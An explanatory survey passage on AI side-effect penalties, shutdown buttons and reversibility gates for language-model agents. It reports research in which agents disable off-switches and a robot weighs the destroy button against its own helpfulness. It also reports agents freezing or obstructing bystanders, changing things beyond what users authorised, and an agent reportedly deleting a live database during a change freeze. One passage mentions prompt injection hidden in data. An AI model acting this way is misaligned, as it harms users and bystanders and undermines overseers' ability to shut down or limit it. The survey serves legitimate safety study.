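Heitzig and Potham's derivation probably overstates how willing the robot would be to be paused. In their numerical example, the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the robot leaves the pause button on as long as the person wants the robot paused less than about 1 step in 11. But their proof scores a step with $y$ bits of power as $-y^{-\xi\eta}$, whereas the objective they define scores it as $-2^{-\xi\eta y}$. Under the defined objective, with ξ and η set to 1, the limit falls to about 1 step in 1,000. The robot still treats the destroy button as worse than the pause button, but it "usually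 allows a pause" only if its help adds just a few bits or people hardly ever pause it.

The more basic problem is that the robot judges the destroy button by its estimate of its own helpfulness, while people want such a button mainly for cases where that estimate is wrong. In the toy model, the robot is helpful, so destroying it can only be a loss. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a designer could make the robot assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start working against people. The button would then have some value in the robot's calculation, but whether the robot left it enabled would depend on how large a chance the designer chose.

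### People who share the space with the user

Most assistants serve one user, and preserving that user's options can reduce other people's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps a manager's calendar flexible by reserving scarce meeting rooms. The assistant can harm the rest of the team without intending to, because its objective doesn't include them.

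To test how common this is, they generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square and got a new goal whenever they reached it. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their current goal. They call the second objective "goal inference", although the assistant could observe the goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence, with 100 grids in each row.

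| What the assistant could do | Empowering the user | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. An assistant with few abilities did about as much harm with either objective, but the choice made a large difference for a more capable one. Yang and colleagues think the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The other assistant measured the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain by freezing them.

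The assistants caused several other obstructions. One that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another narrowed a passage and stayed in it.

In one grid, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need that corner. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. It counts as a loss only because they compared the assistant with one acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing. Some of the percentages in the table may therefore include failures to help, and a designer who wanted to measure only damage would need to use an inactive assistant as the baseline.

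However, empowerment can detect damage that reachability misses. Suppose an assistant opens and closes a door on its own schedule, whatever the bystander does. The bystander still gets into the room, so the room remains reachable, but their choices no longer affect when they get in. Yang and colleagues argue that a measure of influence should count this as a loss.

One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. In a separate set of 110 grids, where people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant, which maximised only the user's empowerment, had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these grids. The new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more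 goals, but the user, who would be the one paying for the assistant, reached significantly fewer.

Adding the user's and the bystander's options together also protects the bystander only weakly. If the user gains 2 bits and the bystander loses their only bit, the sum rises, so the assistant has a reason to make that trade. Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ at 1 would rule this out if both people started with 1 bit, because it gives most weight to whoever has least. A designer could use that formula instead of the sum, though the user would probably give up even more.

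Either way, the designer has to decide whose options count. Yang and colleagues point out that their remedy requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. An assistant that books meeting rooms could perhaps consider everyone in the office but would know very little about the visitors who will need a room next week.

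## Setting the strength of the penalty and testing the agent

After deciding what to preserve, what to compare it with and whose options count, a designer still has to choose a value for β in the formula. As with the box robot and the vase, the agent causes damage if β is too low and does nothing if β is too high.

### Whether any value works

Suppose the wanted plan earns $r_W$ points with a deviation of $d_W$. A damaging plan earns more points, $r_D$, with a larger deviation, $d_D$, and standing still scores 0. The agent chooses the wanted plan when

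$$\frac{r_D - r_W}{d_D - d_W} < \beta < \frac{r_W}{d_W}$$

Such a β exists only if $r_W/d_W$ is greater than $r_D/d_D$, meaning that the wanted plan earns more points per unit of deviation than the damaging one. The box robot in the first section earned 4 points per unit on the detour and 3 on the direct route, so a range of weights worked. The robot that plastered over ten dead light switches earned about 9 points per unit on the detour and 10 on the direct route, so no weight worked. If an agent goes straight from breaking things to standing still even when β is raised in smaller steps, the designer needs a different deviation measure.

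Some designers may find it easier to think in terms of a limit on deviation than a penalty weight. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that a penalty weight can stand for an implied constraint. For the box robot, any β between 2 and 4 has the same effect as the rule "cause at most one unit of deviation". But weights and limits are not always equivalent. A limit between the plastering robot's two deviations would make it take the detour, although no β does. Those deviations differ by only 1/2,048, so the designer would have to know almost exactly where to put the limit.

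### Why a heavier penalty doesn't repair the baseline

The baseline and the deviation measure determine how much each plan deviates, and β only multiplies the result. As β rises, the task reward matters less and the agent moves towards whichever plan has the lowest deviation. If the baseline is the starting state, that plan may be to lock up the cake, in which case raising β makes the agent interfere more reliably. Lowering β may stop the interference, but it also weakens the protection for the vase.

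The designer can tell from the agent's behavior whether the penalty is too heavy or the baseline is faulty. Under too heavy a penalty, an agent with a sound baseline becomes less active, while one with a faulty baseline may start doing things that have nothing to do with its task.

A heavier penalty can also seem to fix a fault when it has only stopped the agent from doing its task. In the 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues, the agent with a starting-state baseline and the agent that learned by trial and error left their off-switches alone only when λ was above 1. Agents in those grids never reach the goal at such weights, so these two probably had no reason to get past the switch.

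### Finding the value

In the laboratory, researchers can try several penalty weights and keep the one with the best hidden performance score, as Krakovna and colleagues did. To write that score, they need a complete list of the possible damage. Such a list is easy to write for a grid where the researcher has placed the only vase. In a real house, it would have to include everything that should stay unharmed, and a designer who had that list could put it directly into the reward.

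A designer without a hidden score can start with a high β and reduce it until the agent does useful work. Turner and colleagues suggest this to avoid deploying an agent that is too careless. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* warns that each reduction may be too large. For example, the box robot needs a β between 2 and 4. If the designer starts at 11 and subtracts 5 each time, the robot stands still at 11 and at 6, then drives through the vase at 1. Smaller steps would help, but nobody knows in advance how wide the range is. Armstrong and Levinstein expected it to be surprisingly narrow for a powerful AI, and hard to find safely.

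An idle agent is also much easier to notice than a careless one. Suppose that, at some value of β, the shortcut saves enough points to outweigh the penalty in only one house in 200. A designer who tries the robot in twenty houses has about a 90% chance of seeing no damage. The designer should therefore make the last few reductions to β in a simulator or a room full of cheap vases.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests also using a large penalty as a signal for the agent to ask its designer before going ahead. The designer then only has to choose a threshold for asking. If it is somewhat too low, the agent asks too many questions, which does much less harm than breaking something.

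The designer can also adjust β while the agent is in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes a rule that raises β after an observed failure and lowers it slightly after each safe action, aiming for a failure rate the designer has chosen. In a text adventure game with labels for unethical actions, a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average game reward fell from 54 to 49. The rule needs someone to observe the failures and a fallback action known to be safe. It works poorly for rare catastrophes because β keeps falling while no failures occur and rises only after the harm.

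Developers may not keep the penalty at a well-chosen strength. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Turner imagined that researchers had built a reliable "impact knob" for advanced AI. He expected competing firms to each turn it up a little at a time until someone turned it too far. This was one reason he had become less hopeful about impact measures for very powerful systems, though he still saw a practical use for them in robots that might break things.

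### A larger test world

A weight that works in a tiny grid is useful only if the method also works in bigger worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It can disturb a moving pattern just by coming close, because no cell next to the agent is born or dies. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large and changeable.

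The following year, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. Their earlier grids had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions. They used a single auxiliary goal, which they generated without choosing what it should protect:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random while the program stored images of the grid. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, learned to reduce each image to one number. That number became the reward for the auxiliary goal.
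2. For the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could still collect after each action.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its real task, with the attainable-utility penalty calculated from this one goal. The penalty weight rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

Raising the penalty's weight during training, the opposite of starting strict, solves a different problem. An agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned its task will settle on doing nothing, so the penalty starts light and grows as the agent learns. The agent may break things while the penalty is light. This does no harm in a simulator, but a robot trained this way in a real house would do damage early on.

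The researchers compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty, one using PPO and the other DQN. Another had an auxiliary goal made from a random weighting of the image, without the autoencoder. The last used PPO with a simple state-preserving objective, a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

The tasks rewarded the agent for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby. The hidden score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent, and each disturbed pattern added about 4 points. The table's middle columns compare the attainable-utility agent with the PPO agent that had no penalty. The last column compares the cell-counting agent with the attainable-utility agent.

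| Task | Reward | Side effects | Penalty for changed cells instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | higher | 28% | less reward, side effects also low |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Build among more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

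In the three tasks without random new cells, the state-preserving penalty protected the green patterns well because little else changed, so counting differences from the start was close to what the hidden score measured. Once cells began appearing at random, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The attainable-utility agent earned more in all four tasks, partly because it could push a crate aside and put it back later with little penalty. The researchers didn't vary the weight of the cell-counting penalty, so a lighter one might have done better.

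In three of the four tasks, avoiding side effects didn't reduce performance compared with PPO, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that it must. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. This benefit may depend on the learning algorithm, since DQN learned the first task more slowly but eventually earned more reward than the penalised agent.

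The success of a single auxiliary goal is surprising, because the earlier calculation suggested that random goals would hardly be affected by damage in a large world. But that calculation assumed an independent random score for every state, whereas the autoencoder gives similar images similar scores. The goal therefore has some structure that a network can learn, and destroying a pattern can make its best outcomes unreachable. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the random weighting of the image also gives similar images similar scores, yet it made little difference in most of the tasks. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals also did worse than agents with one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

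The method also had clearer failures:

- With a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving altogether.
- The researchers tuned their settings on the first task only. With those settings, the agent removed nearly three quarters of the side effects there but only about a quarter when it had to remove red cells.
- Results varied with the randomly generated grids. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects.
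- The main experiments tested each agent on the same eight grids it had trained on. When the researchers trained agents on more grids, side effects tended to increase.

The hidden score covered only the green patterns, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would let itself be switched off. It might not, because the penalty compared one action with one idle step, as it did for the trial-and-error agent that disabled its off-switch in the smaller grids.

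### What researchers have tried since

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, and said such tests are scarce because a general measure of side effects is hard to define. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) counted SafeLife as evidence that his method works beyond small grids. He also wrote that he had no approach that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

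Recent work with penalties of this kind has mostly gone back to small grids. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, used a penalty based on random goals in grids where an agent could smash large water vats. In one grid, a person was trapped in a vat on the agent's shortest route. Without a penalty, the agent freed the person 98.7% of the time by smashing the vat to get through. With the penalty, it almost always spared the vat, so it freed the person only 0.3% of the time. The researchers had to add a separate reward for the person's situation, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

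*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises an action by β times its rate of harm compared with a reference action. A doctor choosing between surgery and a milder treatment could use such a formula. But it penalises harm rather than impact, so someone has to define harm first.

The closest example in language model training is a penalty on listed actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A program checked each action against fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting a database. On a set of command-line tasks, one of these models averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on success. Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, but the penalized model took more useful actions, so it hadn't become passive.

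When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept the penalty, the models stopped solving any tasks. They point out that something similar can happen early in training on a hard task. If every attempt fails, all attempts get the same task reward, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and the attempt that did least scores best.

A list of bans can't cover damage nobody thought to list. The rule for adjusting β in the adventure game uses a broader penalty with language models, but only to choose among the actions they propose, not to train them. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a case in which an impact measure worked in training a large general-purpose model.

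### A test for each fault

A designer can still find many faults cheaply, by building one very small environment for each.

| Fault | Smallest environment | Behaviour to look for | What passing doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | A vase on the short route, with a slightly longer detour | The agent takes the detour and finishes the task | That it protects things its description of the world leaves out |
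| Interference | A person about to eat a dish within the agent's reach, with no task reward | The agent leaves the dish alone | That it would stand aside if the person might have an accident |
| Offsetting | A vase to rescue from a conveyor belt, and in a separate grid a door that lets in the wind | The agent leaves the vase off the belt, and closes the door behind it | That it can separate the good and bad effects of one finished task |
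| Insensitivity to magnitude | A vase the task has to break, then another that a detour would save | The agent still takes the detour | That it would protect the tenth vase after breaking nine |
| Resistance to shutdown | An off-switch the agent can disable, with shutdown a few steps away | The agent neither disables the switch nor shuts itself down early | That it wouldn't build a helper to carry on its work |

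The designer should use the same β in every environment, because the finished agent will have only one β. If each environment needs a different β, the clause has failed.

An agent with no penalty should go through the same tests. It should break the vase and disable the switch, since otherwise those environments can't show whether the penalty prevents anything. But it should usually leave the dish alone and keep the rescued vase off the belt, because it gains nothing by doing otherwise. If only the penalised agent takes the dish, the penalty caused the fault.

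It also helps to run each test first with a program that calculates the best plan exactly, and then with a learning agent. If the exact planner fails, the formula is wrong. If only the learning agent fails, it may have estimated the penalty badly, as the neural network did in the three-coin grid.

In the interference test, the agent must be able to lower its penalty by taking the dish. One agent in the earlier experiments passed only because its penalty was already at the maximum. A designer can also use this test to reject an idea before writing any code. Turner told AXRP about two possible replacements for the do-nothing baseline: a policy that maximises the agent's ability to achieve various goals, and one that keeps that ability at the same level. He expected both to save the sushi from falling off the belt.

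The offsetting test has to continue after the agent collects its reward. In many grids the episode ends at the goal, before an agent that would undo its work can do so. The designer also needs to test the agent with both the conveyor belt and the door, because an agent with the stepwise baseline passes only the conveyor belt test.

To test the size of the penalty, the designer should keep adding vases until the agent stops protecting them, because a test with only two vases could miss the failure. Suppose the penalty is undiscounted relative reachability, β is 20, the task is worth 50 points and a detour loses 1 point. If the task has to break three vases, breaking a fourth adds 1/16 to the deviation and would lose the agent 1.25 points, so it takes the detour. If the task has to break four, breaking a fifth would lose it only about 0.6 points, so it drives straight through.

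The designer should also repeat the shutdown test with a longer delay. The agent that passed in 2019 simulated nine steps of doing nothing, and shutdown was two steps away. If shutdown is fifty steps away, the agent is still running when the simulation ends and could disable the switch later. Disabling it now therefore barely changes its attainable utilities, so the penalty may be too small to stop it.

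After these grids, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* recommends testing the agent in a series of increasingly realistic environments. Its example is a trading AI, which the designer could run on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme ones. But recorded prices don't respond to the AI's trades, so replaying them can't show how the AI affects the market. To test an impact penalty, the designer needs a simulated market in which a large sale lowers the price.

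## Giving either objective to a language-model agent in words

Someone who deploys a language-model agent usually has no reward function to subtract a penalty from, so they write the protective clause as a sentence in the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it starts work. The agent acts through *tools*, programs that read an inbox, edit a file or query a database.

An instruction such as "change nothing else" leaves out what the designer of a formula has to specify. It has no baseline, so it is unclear whether the model should undo a colleague's edit made halfway through the task. It has no deviation measure, so it is unclear whether creating a file is as much of a change as deleting one. It also has no penalty weight, so the model has to judge how much of the task to give up to comply.

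One large advantage of stating the objective in words is that a model trained on human writing has picked up many of the implied terms people rely on, so it is unlikely to take "change nothing else" as an order to stop colleagues from editing their own files. The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate what the model will do. If the objective were a formula, a designer could remove the task reward and work out whether doing nothing is still optimal, but the designer can only test a sentence by trying it on many requests and watching what happens.

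### Two sentences and five actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of sales reports and save the summary. The designer adds either "change nothing else", which is a state-preserving objective, or "do nothing that cannot be undone", which is an option-preserving one. While doing this task, the agent could take five actions that the user never mentioned.

On a narrow reading, each sentence forbids as little as its words allow, so "change" covers only the contents of things that already exist, and reversing a setting or sending a correction counts as undoing an action. On a broad reading, each sentence forbids as much as its words allow, so "change" also covers new files and effects on what other people know, and nobody can undo a disclosure. The table is the author's own example.

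| Action | "Change nothing else", narrow | "Change nothing else", broad | "Do nothing that cannot be undone", narrow | "Do nothing that cannot be undone", broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a temporary file | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Delete a backed-up file | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed if the agent can restore it |
| Send an email | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
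| Publish a private document | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Read confidential data | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

The two sentences lead to different results on both readings only for the deletion. For the email and the private document, the result depends only on how the model reads the sentence, whichever one the designer picks. Hardly any user would want the narrow reading of "change nothing else", which forbids deleting a file that anyone could restore but allows publishing the private document, since publishing changes who can open the document but not its contents.

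Neither instruction reliably keeps an agent away from confidential data. Reading a payroll file doesn't change it, and whether the reading can be undone depends on what happens next. If someone wipes the agent's memory of the session, the figures may not have spread, but if the agent quotes them in an email, the disclosure can't be undone. A designer who wants to keep the agent out of the payroll folder needs a separate rule about access.

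Researchers who classify agents' actions disagree about email too. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats a sent email as something the agent can remedy by sending a correction. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) puts it in the most serious category, because the recipients have already read it. Both choices are reasonable, so a designer can't count on a model to pick the intended one from a one-sentence instruction.

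The designer can close some of the gap by spelling out cases, for example: "Edit only the summary. You may create temporary files if you delete them afterwards. Ask me before anyone else sees anything." Like Turner's whitelist, these instructions list the permitted changes instead of the forbidden ones.

### Requests that leave their scope unstated

SABENCH, the set of office tasks from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, measures what agents do when nobody spells out such cases. Each task lists the changes the user authorised, and a program replays everything the agent changed and flags whatever isn't on the list. SABENCH therefore scores agents against a strict version of "change nothing else", although the 11 models were not given that instruction. Even this strict version needed an exception to let an agent mark a message as read when it also replies to it or files it.

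The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request and 8.4% on the others. The prompt had told every model to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, so in more than a third of the ambiguous cases the model either didn't notice the ambiguity or acted anyway.

A clear request can also leave its scope open. In one of the tasks with a linked internal ticket, four of the 11 models answered the client's email as asked and then commented on the ticket. Models made unauthorised changes about twice as often in tasks with linked objects, such as recurring meetings or an email with a matching ticket, as in tasks where the target was mostly isolated.

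So when a user doesn't state the scope, the model chooses one, often broader than the user's words support. This also varies a lot between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the user's goal in roughly 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. An instruction that works well with one model may therefore be too loose for another, and a designer who checks only whether tasks were finished won't notice.

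People don't fully agree on scope either. Three volunteers judged 106 of the possible changes without seeing the benchmark's answers. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. So some of the 15.2% is probably honest disagreement about what a request covers.

The rate falls to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the organisation count as violations. This is a rough stand-in for "do nothing that cannot be undone", since an agent can delete a comment on an internal ticket but can't recall an email sent to a customer, though it misses permanent damage inside the organisation. By this looser standard, the models broke the rule on 27.3% of the ambiguous tasks and 2.0% of the others. Most of the changes that would be hardest to undo came from requests where asking a question would have helped.

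The researchers also instructed three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. They tested this on the 115 tasks with ambiguous requests or linked objects, and unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%. With GPT-5.4, unauthorised changes visible outside the organisation fell from 12.2% of runs to none. These models asked because they were instructed to, unlike Heitzig and Potham's robot, which asked for confirmation because its formula made asking worthwhile.

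The instruction also lowered the success rate, the share of runs that met the goal, by 13 to 17 percentage points. The drop would probably be smaller with a real user, who could say yes and let the work continue. Nobody in the benchmark answers the agent's questions, so a run that stops to ask can't finish. Telling the models to first list all their intended changes lowered the success rate by less than 7 points, but it clearly reduced violations for only one of the three models.

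Another approach is to check preservation separately instead of relying on the agent to interpret an instruction correctly. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built TaskVM, a system in which the user lists the facts that must stay the same. If someone postpones a project briefing by a day, for instance, the calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight that is already booked must not. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, uses fresh screenshots to check whether the listed facts still hold.

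TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks. The same model did so in 18 when working directly from instructions and in 17 when working with a written plan. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct version, and three extra tasks out of 36 is weak evidence of an improvement. The check also covers only facts that the user thought to list and that appear on a screen, so it replaces "change nothing else" with "don't change these things".

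### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

"Do nothing that cannot be undone" is easier to enforce in software, because a program can look up each action before the agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five *reversibility classes* for this purpose:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since nothing changed | Reading a value from a database | Act |
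| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to something | Ask every time |
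| R4 | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act without approval |

Their program handles each proposed action, or *call* to a tool, in several steps:

1. It looks up the tool in a registry, which gives the class of the tool's most serious effect.
2. It checks the details of the call against a list of exceptions. Previewing a file edit, for example, can get a lower class than making the edit.
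3. If it doesn't recognise the tool and has no trusted label for it, it assigns R4.
4. If the agent has already read data in this session, any call that could send data out becomes R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.
5. A permission gate asks a person before any call in R2, R3 or R4. For R0 and R1, it leaves the agent's existing permissions in force.

No language model takes part in these steps, so the outcome doesn't depend on how a model reads a sentence. It depends instead on the judgment of whoever fills in the registry. The fourth step also addresses the payroll problem by letting the agent read the file but then requiring approval before it sends anything to an unapproved address.

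Many tools already carry simpler labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and the results matched their own registry for 363 of them. No combination of labels produced R2, because the labels can't show that someone can put an action right with modest effort or expense.

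The difference would change whether the gate requests approval for 61 tools. With the translated labels, the agent could use 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, and the gate would request approval for 41 tools that don't need it according to the registry. The protocol's specification also warns against relying on the labels unless their source is trustworthy, since a careless or dishonest maker could mark a destructive tool as read-only.

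The registry is a draft that its makers wrote with AI assistance, so these differences don't show that the labels are wrong. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, also with AI suggestions, the resulting class matched the registry's for only 75 and was stricter for 67. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, which are the same points that separate a narrow reading from a broad one.

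Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the gate would have required approval. They compared it with a simpler rule that requires approval before every change, which is close to enforcing "change nothing else". In some runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in the data to make the agent do something harmful. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to specific actions. The gate would have required approval for all 29, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. But the extra 11 all came from treating web visits as possible data leaks, not from distinguishing reversible from irreversible changes.

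On the 1,209 runs without an attack, the agent would have had to ask 1,904 times under the gate and 1,895 times under the simpler rule. Even with web visits treated as ordinary reading, the gate would have required 1,891 requests, four fewer than the simpler rule. This is disappointing, because the main reason to allow reversible changes is to let the agent ask less often. These tasks probably involved very few changes that the agent could have reversed exactly and without anyone seeing them. An agent that mostly edits private drafts might benefit much more from the gate.

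### Where undo fails

Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner can't help once an agent has done something irreversible. If a user changes their mind after a payment has settled, for example, no agent can fully meet the new request. Their proof follows almost directly from how they define the classes, but it points to a practical remedy. A designer can add tools that cancel or reverse actions, and can have the agent leave irreversible steps until last.

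An undo command does not guarantee exact recovery either. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it: a complete record of the earlier state, an agent with the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. They then tested several kinds of undo on small cases.

In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague later added to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four trials. A program that instead compared the original, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

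Other cases failed in similar ways:

- An agent created a database table, and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state and destroyed the new row.
- In Git, a system that records versions of files, the documented way to undo a saved version restored the files. But if the user had been in the middle of combining two sets of changes, it lost the record that they were doing so.
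- Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. "Close the tab" therefore has no single class.

The colleague's paragraph was lost because of the same fault that affects the starting-state baseline: restoring the starting state also removes whatever other people have done in the meantime. In a shared workspace, the agent should reverse only its own effects. That brings the baseline for the undo closer to what would have happened without the agent.

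### Whether small models act on what their tools change

Even a good set of classes helps only if something applies it. A gate outside the model can do this, but it would be simpler if the model itself recognised irreversible actions. Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether small open models do so in a simulated office. They told the models to confirm with the user before any irreversible action, which is close to the second of the two sentences above. The models saw each tool's name, description and inputs, but no label indicating whether its effects were reversible.

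One of them, Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. This pattern is consistent with a narrow reading of "irreversible", but the test measured only behaviour, so the model may have classified sending an email as irreversible and still done it without asking.

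Training on examples of correct behaviour removed these violations on the office tools. The researchers then tested the models in a simulated online shop with tools that weren't in the training. The untrained Qwen3-4B made seven unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. Two versions trained on the office examples made 24 and 37. When asked to buy something, they often paid without confirming first. They had apparently learned to confirm based on the names of the office tools rather than the kind of effect a tool has.

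The researchers trained another version of the model that could see the labels, with each tool's effect written into its description, and renamed some of the tools so that it couldn't rely on their names. It still made 19 unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop, compared with 24 without the labels, and the improvement in its overall rate of violations was too small to rule out chance. Labels may work better with more varied training or in larger models, but a designer can't assume that a small model will act on a warning in a tool's description.

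### A ban on change and a guarantee of recovery

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, and the data turned out to be recoverable. The comparison between the two safeguards relies only on these details and would be the same if the case were invented.

A freeze is the plainest form of the instruction "change nothing". When it is given only in words, it works only if the agent understands, remembers and follows it. If the agent still has permission to delete tables, nothing else prevents it from deleting them. Recovery from a backup is more robust because it works no matter how badly the agent misread its instructions.

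But the ability to recover protects against less than a freeze does. Suppose the company makes a backup at midnight and the agent deletes the database at six in the evening. Restoring the backup loses 18 hours of orders, and customers can't use the service in the meantime. If the agent had also copied the customer list to a public page, restoring the backup wouldn't make the list private again. A freeze that held would have prevented the lost orders, the outage and the leak.

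The operator can use both objectives. They can enforce the freeze by removing the agent's permission to write to the live database, instead of relying on a written instruction. They can also keep backups that the agent has no permission to alter, since an agent that can delete both the data and the backups can make the loss permanent. For the cases in between, a gate such as Waghmare and Sufi's would require a person's confirmation before the agent acts. A deletion that only a person can reverse belongs at least in R3, even if the reversal is certain to work.

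### What developers write in their own rules

The companies that train the models also write protective clauses, which apply before any user adds one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition says the model "should take extra care" with tool calls whose side effects are "difficult or impossible to reverse", such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

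OpenAI therefore asks for some of each objective without turning either into a ban. The phrase "extra care" works like a penalty weight of unspecified size, so the model has to decide whether care means checking for a backup, asking the user or not acting at all. The guidance is more specific about misunderstood requests. OpenAI describes a user who asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file, and it recommends clarifying questions when an action depends heavily on what the user meant. When two of OpenAI's highest-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which is safer for an office assistant than for a driver.

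Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values the company wants its Claude models to have. They write that humanity needs to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes" in its transition to powerful AI, but they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They also write that excessive caution has downsides, so abandoning a task to avoid writing a temporary file wouldn't count as safe.

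Askell and colleagues give a further reason for avoiding unexplained rules. They think training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change how it acts much more widely. Kovalenko and Redchych saw something like this on a small scale. When they trained a model to decline requests that none of its tools could serve, it became better at declining, but its unconfirmed destructive actions in the online shop rose from 24 to 64. This supports the worry about narrow training, but it doesn't show that a model trained to use its judgment would have done better.

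Both companies describe how they want their models to behave and acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. Askell and colleagues still support firm rules where errors are severe enough that people need to be able to predict what the model will do. By that standard, an agent needs a firm rule about publishing private documents but can decide for itself whether it needs a temporary file.
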